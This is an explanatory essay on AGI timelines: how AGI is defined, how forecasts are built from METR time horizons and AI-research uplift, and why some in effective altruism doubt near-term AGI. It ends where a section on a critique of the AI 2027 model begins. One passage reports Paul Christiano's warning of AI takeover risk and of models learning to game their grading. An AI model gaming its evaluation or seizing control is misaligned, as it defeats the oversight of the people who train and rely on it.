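# Scepticism about near-term AGI inside and outside effective altruism, and how expected arrival dates affect AI-risk priorities

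## What a belief about AGI timelines is, and whose beliefs are compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the work people do. People disagree widely about when it will arrive, and some hold that it already has. A person's beliefs about the date are called a timeline. Timelines matter especially in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, where AI risk is among the main causes. EA members tend to expect AGI sooner than most AI researchers, professional forecasters and economists do, though a vocal minority of members thinks the majority is wrong, or at least far too confident. Timelines affect practical decisions such as whether to begin a doctorate on making AGI safe, which makes little sense for someone who expects AGI in three years but may make very good sense for someone who expects it in thirty.

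People disagree about AGI timelines partly because they use "AGI" to mean different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, concludes that loose definitions explain some of the gap between forecasts, but that a good deal of real disagreement remains.

### What counts as AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems usable in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, independently came up with the term in 2001 and suggested it to the researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title. Companies and researchers have since set their own thresholds. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform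 humans at most economically valuable work". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares this with Google's definition, which is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The same paper cites leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI used a financial threshold, making $100 billion in profits a condition for declaring AGI.

Definitions of AGI differ most obviously on physical work. OpenAI's wording does not exempt it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, but deliberately leaves out motor skills so as to measure only mental ability. Someone who expects software to advance faster than robotics can therefore give dates years apart for AGI under the two definitions. For some purposes the later date hardly matters. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that an AI system could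 threaten national security while still unable to fold clothes or drive a car, and recommends watching for specific dangerous abilities (sophisticated cyberattack, expert virology, AI research without human help) instead of a single AGI threshold.

Definitions also differ on cost, which is easier to overlook. For its regular panel survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Katja Grace and colleagues' question about "full automation of labor" in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) is stricter, requiring machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. A system that matches a good accountant at three times the accountant's salary would meet the institute's cost limit but not Grace and colleagues'.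 At a hundred times the salary it would fail both, but it could still satisfy Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which sets no cost limit.

Forecasts also differ in whether they date what someone could build or what people use. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so an occupation counts as automatable once machines could do it, even if no employer has adopted them. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a commercially available product. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; businesses and consumers then take it up; and later it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. The gaps between stages vary widely. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show sector-wide productivity gains, while ChatGPT reached 100 million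 users within two months. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist and economists when it will have effects, so a researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right.

Whether these definitions require "most" or "all" matters as much as anything else in them. OpenAI and Google require most work or most tasks. Grace and colleagues ask about every occupation, and in a companion question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) about every task. The Forecasting Research Institute includes every primarily non-physical occupation, but requires only 90% of the useful non-physical tasks within each. If the last few per cent of tasks are much harder than the rest, AI could meet that threshold many years before it could do all of them. The definitions also differ in which humans they compare AI with. Burnell and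 colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute uses the 90th percentile of professionals in each field, a much higher standard.

Whether AGI is still in the future now depends on these choices. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. Four academics at the University of California San Diego, whose work Erika Johnson describes for the university, had already argued in *Nature* that human-level AI is here. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates its arrival to the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained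 them to do. Goertzel disagrees, and told George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that Astra only does faster what he could do himself and that it lacks a creative spark. No further test result would obviously settle this disagreement. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested one claim that AGI had arrived against five families of definition, and only one certified it. The scoring was the author's own, but it is hard to dispute that the same machine passes or fails depending on what the definition measures.

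The term "AGI" is still useful for planning, even if people will disagree about exactly when it has arrived. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can plan for the cloud from the valley, and they start to argue about whether they are inside it only when the mist surrounds them. Ord's own forecasts use a higher threshold, "transformative AI", meaning systems that could take over the world if their goals were wrong and that double the pace of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because safety work needs to have succeeded by roughly that point.

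### A timeline is a spread of probabilities

Even with a fixed definition of AGI, a single year is a poor summary of someone's timeline, which is a probability for each possible arrival date. Several numbers can describe it. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year by which the person gives AGI a 50% chance of existing. An 80% interval runs from the year by which they give it a 10% chance to the year by which they give it a 90% chance.

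These can be far apart, because most people's distributions have a long tail to the right. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading proponent of the view that AGI will arrive early. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of its happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The median was four years away when Ord wrote, but most listeners would take "four years" to mean three to five.

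A median can also hide how likely someone thinks AGI is in the next few years. Take three imaginary people, each with a median of 2035:

| Chance of AGI by the end of | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2060 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 50% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Ben | 20% | 50% | 68% | 88% | 95% |
| Chloe | 40% | 50% | 54% | 62% | 70% |

Ana thinks of AGI as an engineering project with a known schedule. Chloe thinks that present methods will either produce AGI very soon or stall, in which case it could take generations. Ben's view is between theirs. The three would look identical in a survey that recorded only medians, although Chloe gives AGI by 2030 twenty times the chance that Ana does. Ana is by far the most confident about the date, and she would be the most surprised to see AGI in 2029. She would be just as surprised if it had not arrived by 2041, which would not surprise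 Chloe at all. An early median and high confidence are therefore separate properties of a forecast, and someone can think AGI has a high chance of arriving in the next few years without being certain or giving a narrow range of dates.

How far people's medians differ also doesn't show how unsure each person is. If a hundred people all shared Chloe's beliefs, they would all give a median of 2035 in a poll, which would look like perfect agreement about the date even though every one of them was deeply unsure.

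Some surveys split the question in two. The Forecasting Research Institute first asks how likely it is that most of its panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then asks for the year, assuming that this happens. A person who answers 60% to the first question and gives a median of 2050 to the second puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at 30% (half of 60%), and their median without that assumption is well after 2050. Someone who thinks AGI will probably never arrive has no median year.

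### Four claims that pass for scepticism

The label "sceptic" is used for anyone who doubts that AGI is close, and it covers at least four separate claims. The simplest is that the median estimate for AGI's arrival is late. Ord's example is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. That is late for people who expect AGI this decade, but it still implies enormous change within a working lifetime and is compatible with a fair chance of AGI much earlier.

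Assigning AGI a low probability by a near date is different from having a late median, and is often a stronger claim. Ana thinks AGI is unlikely by 2030, but her median is not late. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at one in ten thousand is making an extremely confident forecast and needs strong evidence for it, as does someone who puts the chance at 95%.

Very wide uncertainty can sound like scepticism, since anyone who holds it will reject a confident date. For example, Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed people should leave everyone with a broad spread, and he doesn't think this uncertainty is a reason to relax. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't act as though it won't erupt just because experts also find that outcome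 credible.

Finally, some people refuse to forecast at all. The physicist David Deutsch argues that nobody can predict the content of knowledge that nobody yet has. If AGI depends on an undiscovered theory of intelligence, a median year for it may be little better than a random number. This argument counts against confident late dates as much as early ones. In practice, people often decline to name a median year but insist that AGI by 2035 is out of the question. The two positions are compatible, but the second is itself a forecast and needs a separate argument.

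The four claims would fare differently if AGI arrived in 2030. Anyone who gave that one chance in ten thousand would have been badly wrong. Erdil's median would look poor, though one early arrival can't refute a 50% estimate. Ord's spread already allows for a 2030 arrival. In what follows, a timeline sceptic is someone who thinks AGI is unlikely within about ten years or who thinks confident forecasts of it are unjustified. An imminence belief is the view that AGI is likely within about ten years.

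### How EA came to AI, and the groups beside it

EA took up global poverty before AI. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income to help those in the poorest countries, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. The ideas that drew the movement towards AI were already in circulation. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that humanity's future could hold so many lives that even a slight reduction in existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) would outweigh almost any other benefit. People who accepted that argument then asked which threats were largest and which had the fewest people working on them, and advanced AI ranked high on both counts. Funding followed, and in 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, a large funder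 close to the movement and now called Coefficient Giving, wrote that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of funding work on AI risk. Existential risk moved from a minority concern to the centre of EA in the late 2010s, and Ord's book on the subject, *The Precipice* (2020), drew more people in.

Many effective altruists joined the movement to work on global poverty or animal welfare and still do, so EA is a broader group than the people who work on AI safety for a living. The two groups overlap, but many AI safety professionals have no tie to EA. Early AGI dates among these professionals are partly a result of self-selection, because someone who thinks AGI is a century away seldom makes a career of preparing for it.

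Outside these circles, the usual comparison is with published AI researchers, whom surveyors find through papers at the leading conferences. They know the technology first-hand but, as Sarma and colleagues point out, have no track record of predicting AGI. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusual accuracy on short-range questions about world events, but it is unknown whether that skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away. Economists bring evidence on how slowly past technologies spread, and they tend to forecast the spread of a technology rather than its invention. Opinion polls and panels provide the views of the general public. The groups can overlap in a single survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, counts economists among its "experts", together with AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers, so its expert figures do not represent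 AI researchers alone.

### Three meanings of caution

"Caution" is almost as confusing a term as "scepticism" in discussions of what people should do about AI risk. It often means wanting AI built more slowly. In July 2026 Ord told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he prefers a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to a pause. A pause suggests that development restarts by default, whereas a moratorium stays in place until somebody makes a compelling case for lifting it.

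Caution can also mean avoiding hasty or irreversible interventions by people trying to reduce AI risk. They might push through a law that fits only today's companies, or stake their credibility on a date that passes without AGI. Ord fears that some in the AI safety community will sacrifice their principles to please the companies currently in the lead, a compromise that would look much worse if AGI arrives in 2038 with different companies leading.

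Hedging means spreading effort so that some of it pays off if AGI comes next year and some if it comes after 2040. Ord thinks governments hedge too little against early arrival, but he suspects that the people already working on AI risk may have moved from hedging to betting on an early date.

Ord is cautious in all these ways, but these kinds of caution can conflict. A campaigner who wants an emergency ban on training larger models this year is cautious about AI but may be incautious about policy. An official who waits for better evidence before regulating avoids a hasty law but leaves the country unprotected if AGI comes early.

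## The case for expecting AGI soon

People who expect AGI within about ten years argue mostly from trends. The measured abilities of AI systems have risen steadily, driven by growth in computing power, better algorithms and more money, all of which continue. AI also now does some of the research that produces better AI, which should sustain progress and may speed it up. They conclude that a few more years of this would probably produce AGI. The argument doesn't require a theory of intelligence, but it does depend on the trends continuing and on skill at the tasks researchers can measure carrying over to the rest of human work. The second is harder to show.

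### Rising capability

The best-known trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR rates a model by the length of task it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays experienced software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits the curve p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β) to the results, where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which p is one half.

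A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes them several times faster. The model doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates that the time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete as measured by how long those tasks take people, has doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. By spring 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the test, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and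 colleagues, 2026) presented METR's updated measurements that November, using much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates for individual models. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The doubling time also matters more for forecasting when AGI will arrive,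 because at the current pace a forecast that started from a horizon 2.3 times too high would be only about four months too early.

Other measures also show an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted various curves to older results and tested how well they predicted newer ones. Progress had sped up on three of its four measures, including METR's horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The exception was a set of machine-learning problems on which models had only five attempts and no outside tools. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were improving two to three times as fast as other models.

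Some forecasters who follow these trends closely have still underestimated them. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, gave median predictions of a 24-hour time horizon and an ECI score of 169 for the end of the year. By March, Cotra considered the software forecasts much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record ECI score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is five points above Cotra's median, but a few points on this index mean little. The same newsletter put GPT-6 Astra at 169, while Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had put it at 166. The working-week horizon is well above Cotra's median, though METR's change of tasks makes that comparison inexact.

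Cotra's forecast for mathematics was further off. She had thought that at the end of 2026 AI would probably still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. In September, as Live Science reported, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.) In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems are hard even to solve approximately. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) relays the view of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, that the proof uses a completely new construction,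 which would count against the claim that AI can only recombine what people have already done.

There is also evidence from pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text before developers train it for particular uses. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on code it had held back from training. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so two years of ordinary human research took effect at once. If so, the faster decline reflects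 catching up and should not last. The data include too few models since February to rule this out yet.

### Growing inputs

Proponents expect capability to keep rising because they know a good deal about what drives it. Sarma and colleagues criticise most forecasting methods, but they think three inputs have real predictive value: trends in computing power, which follow from the economics of hardware; the judgement of investors, who back it with their own money; and the fairly regular improvement of models with scale.

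Forecasters often combine hardware and algorithms into effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. Doubling the computing power and tripling the algorithms' efficiency gives six times the effective compute. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points to the ECI. In August 2026 it estimated ECI growth at 15 points a year.

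Revenue pays for much of this. The same group notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue (a month's revenue times twelve) had grown tenfold a year for several years, and expects five- to sevenfold growth from here. Even that can't continue for long, because at fivefold a year $30 billion becomes more than $18 trillion within four years. Growth in spending must therefore slow well within the ten-year window. The argument for early AGI can still hold if AI takes over much of the research before the slowdown.

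### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

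An AI can lead a project without making it any faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined speed directly, using internal data and staff interviews. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the assessment, scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. That is 1.9 times as fast, though other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

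If METR is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability grows through better algorithms and more computing power. If the two had contributed equally and only algorithmic progress sped up, it would have to triple for total progress to double. Cotra allows for a speedup in algorithmic progress of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, so that output varies with the square root of each, then tripling output with the same computing power takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Better algorithms also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ideas, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. Cotra estimates that AI currently speeds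 researchers up around tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

The tenfold figure depends on METR's guess about the cause and the assumption about square roots, and Cotra calls it very uncertain. Controlled evidence shows a smaller gain. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with a single task. Because it compared two AI models released within the same year, the gain over working without AI could be much larger.

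Proponents care so much about this premise because better AI could speed up AI research, which would produce better AI sooner. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of such compounding implies superintelligence within a year. In January she had given only a 10% chance that AI would come close to fully automating AI research by the end of 2026.

### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

Turning these trends into a date requires choosing a milestone. The AI Futures Project's first is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group used to forecast this milestone by extending METR's time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling METR's tasks "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". By August 2026 the group saw "huge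 weaknesses" in the method. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how much the doublings should speed up.

The group now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up at all, so the simple version of the model assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals:

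months to Automated Coder = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median values in August were 2 for today's uplift (u), 20 for the uplift an Automated Coder would provide (U) and 5 months for the doubling time (D). Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow 19-fold, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. His rough lower bound for today's uplift was 1.04, which is barely any help. Even with that value, the formula gives spring 2030 if the doubling time stays at five months.

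That doubling time is the weak point. Kokotajlo's evidence for it includes surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. People tend to overrate how much a tool helps them, but Kokotajlo replies that a steady bias would not affect the growth rate much, and he uses a longer doubling time than the surveys suggest.

The full model also dates the Automated Coder from time horizons and company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. The authors find this encouraging, but they chose many of the inputs by judgement and say they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. From the Automated Coder onwards, the model simulates AI doing a growing share of the research, limited by the computing power available for experiments and the time needed to train new models. Brendan Halstead, one of the authors, thought the results were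 too confident. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80% to allow for what the model leaves out.

The group has since moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, the earliest forecast had been Kokotajlo's, which gave a 50% chance of arrival before 2029. METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted the change. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, then AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level reached five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario.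 The forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they rely heavily on a report whose most important evidence is secret.

Some models of this kind give later dates. Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler one with eight parameters, which METR's *Notes* summarises. In February 2026 it predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032, still well within the ten-year window.

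Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is more worried about what such systems would do. In November 2026, he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His warning implies a substantial chance that AI able to overpower humanity will exist by late 2029. It is still compatible with a median date for AGI more than three years away, because a risk can be high well below 50%.

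### From checkable tasks to most work

The most disputable premise is that progress on checkable tasks will carry over to work in general. Most of the evidence comes from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models on enormous numbers of problems by rewarding correct solutions, a method called reinforcement learning. This training is much harder when success is vague or slow to appear, as in managing a team or choosing a research direction.

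The late-2026 results show the gap clearly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included a task in which models designed new tests of AI, and that METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

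Proponents can accept all this and reply that AI is behind at other kinds of work but improving there too. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, though from less robust data, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. On an exponential trend, even a huge lag closes quickly. The table assumes that the time horizon for software was 40 hours in November 2026. It shows when a field would reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, if its horizon is now equal to that for software, 100 times shorter or 1,000 times shorter.

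| Horizon today, compared with software | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| 100 times shorter | mid-2030 | early 2034 |
| 1,000 times shorter | mid-2031 | end of 2035 |

Every date falls within ten years, even for a field where today's best models can manage only two- or three-minute tasks. The calculation assumes that each field improves as fast as software has. Sceptics doubt this because developers have aimed their training at software. A one-year horizon would not amount to AGI either, because METR's tasks are well specified and suit someone with no background knowledge of the project, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody can score automatically.

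A second defence rests on pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the techniques applied to AI models mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. On this view, a better predictor should be better at judgement as well as code, because the data contains both. OpenAI's published measurements cover only its own code, so they don't yet show that better prediction improves judgement.

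Proponents can also argue that AI only has to be good at AI research to speed that research up, and much of the work is programming and experiments with measurable results. Automated researchers could then work on whatever still holds AI back in other fields, including the difficulty of training for judgement. This argument greatly reduces what AI must be able to do first, but AI would still need some judgement, because research also involves deciding what is worth doing. Designing tests of AI is part of AI research, and METR's staff found no use for any of the models' designs. Halstead points to preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to pick promising ideas, but those results also come from tasks with checkable answers.

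## The case for doubting that AGI is near

Sceptics within EA doubt both steps of this argument, that the trends will continue and that skill at measurable tasks will carry over to other work. Some also distrust the way belief in near-term AGI has spread. Most of their essays date from 2025 or earlier, and the results of 2026 contradict several of their claims about what AI could not do. That weakens their case for a late date but doesn't by itself make an early one likely, because AI can pass a test that a sceptic expected it to fail and still be far from doing most human work.

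### Benchmarks and general competence

James Fodor, a cognitive science researcher, has criticised EA's mainstream views on AI since 2018. In May 2025 he responded to an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. As Fodor read them, they expected AI to surpass the best human researchers in basically every important cognitive field within five years, and they based this on rapidly rising scores on a few benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice science questions, machine-learning exercises and real software tasks.

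Fodor objects that nobody has shown what these scores predict. Psychologists who design an intelligence test have to check that it predicts performance on other tasks. Developers of AI benchmarks have done much less of this checking, and the research that exists often finds that high scores don't carry over to other tasks. The questions may have leaked into the training data. Models often rely on surface patterns, so they do worse on harder versions of the questions, and the reasoning they offer may have little to do with how they reached the answer. Fodor's most recent example was a set of new mathematics problems on which the best model scored 25% and all the others less than 5%.

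One of the two essayists replied that scores needn't carry over to real work, but that the best models are still broad in a meaningful sense. He would expect them to do well on the large majority of tasks in a wide-ranging list of cognitive tasks written before anyone had seen what language models could do. He also explained why this breadth might change less than it seems. If AI speeds up a fifth of a researcher's work a thousandfold and can't help with the rest, the researcher gets only 25% more done, because the other four-fifths takes as long as before. Like Fodor, he thought it unlikely that AI would outdo people at essentially every cognitive skill by 2030, so they disagreed more about the value of the evidence than about the date.

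Some of Fodor's premises are now out of date. OpenAI's agents can't have solved the Navier–Stokes problem by memorising the answer, because no solution had been published. Fodor also knew of no case in which language models had significantly accelerated scientific research. There are now several in mathematics, and probably another in AI research if METR is right about Anthropic.

His point about what the scores predict has held up better. AI can now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, yet it still did poorly at METR's test-design task and Epoch AI's office work. Fodor also expects the practical effects of language models to take decades, as reliability problems and organisational inertia slow adoption. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan likewise expect the pace to depend on human and organisational change. The effects could be slow to appear even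 if AGI, defined by what machines can do, arrives early.

*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* (Yarrow Bouchard, 2025) adds that failing a test can be much more informative than passing it. A computer that can't play chess is probably nowhere near AGI, but IBM's Deep Blue played it very well in 1996 and AGI did not follow. If failing a test is evidence that AGI is far off, passing it must be evidence that AGI is close, but that evidence can be much weaker. Suppose a system close to AGI would pass some test 99% of the time and a system far from AGI 80% of the time. A failure then favours "far" by 20 to 1, while a pass favours "close" by only about 1.2 to 1.

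The mathematical results of 2026 deserve more weight than a chess victory, since they surprised even Ajeya Cotra. How much more weight they deserve depends on whether mathematics is a special case because computers can check its answers.

### The limits of scaling

Fodor also doubted that progress would continue at the same pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse had estimated that AI's total research effort was growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's, because more computing power and better algorithms multiplied AI's effort by 25 each year while the number of human researchers grew by 4%. Fodor considered the comparison unfair because it counted every improvement in AI's hardware and software but ignored improvements in human researchers' tools. He also expected the sources of growth to fail together, since investors would stop paying for computing power if algorithms stopped improving.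 He saw possible early signs of this in the mixed reception of Meta's Llama 4 and in OpenAI's decision to withdraw the expensive GPT-4.5 from its API.

The essayist who replied agreed that early dates for AGI looked less likely than they had six months or a year before. But he pointed out that the computing power used in training had grown about 100-million-fold since researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that performance had improved predictably over almost as wide a range of computing power. Someone who knew only this would have no particular reason to expect the trend to break at the next step.

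The signs of a slowdown in 2025 now look temporary, because progress on benchmarks and in pretraining has accelerated. Fodor's doubts about a self-sustaining feedback loop are harder to dismiss. MacAskill and Moorhouse cited evidence that doubling research effort more than doubles performance, but it came from four narrow areas of software, one of which had only four years of data. METR's assessment of Anthropic addresses the question more directly, though much of its evidence is secret.

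Bouchard's more basic objection to scaling is that general intelligence means learning quickly from little data, and AI learns extremely slowly. For this reason, in November 2025 Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well below one in 1,000, and possibly below one in 10,000. The main example was AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II. After imitating human games, AlphaStar needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of play against itself to reach the top league. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have played for 23 years, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much practice.

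Developers usually make up for slow learning with more data and computing power, and Bouchard thinks both are running out. For many skills the data doesn't exist. There are almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions, for example, because of privacy concerns. Bouchard also cites Toby Ord's rough estimate that getting a gain from reinforcement learning as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times the total training compute of Grok 4. That would mean building a million data centres the size of xAI's and using five years of the world's electricity.

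The AlphaStar comparison probably overstates the gap, because human players come to the game with evolved eyesight and years of other experience. Developers can also copy a trained model, so it has to learn a skill only once, and current models can learn a good deal from instructions and examples without retraining, which AlphaStar could not do. These replies are strongest for skills that stay the same. Bouchard argues that most jobs keep changing, and that a worker who needs thousands of times as much experience as a person will always be behind.

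One of Bouchard's premises has failed. Bouchard asked why language models, with perhaps a billion users, had not produced one correct and novel idea in any academic field, and took this as evidence that they can barely go beyond their training data. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is such an idea, if Dana Moshkovitz is right that its construction is completely new. Odds below one in 1,000 are hard to defend without a premise that supported them so directly. Ord's estimate covers only one way of improving models, and OpenAI has since reported rapid gains from another, pretraining. But no result in mathematics shows that AI can learn an unfamiliar job from as little experience as a person needs.

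Bouchard also cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. A commenter replied that someone who calls an event unlikely may still give it a 10% chance, which would be ample reason to prepare for it. This is a good reason for EA not to drop the subject, but the commenter concedes that most of these experts did not expect current approaches to be enough.

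### Forecasting models and the choice of curve

The scenario *AI 2027* came with a forecasting model that many readers took as rigorous support for its dates. A computational physicist who writes on the EA Forum under the pseudonym titotal examined the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) and concluded that its results depended heavily on choices the data could not justify.

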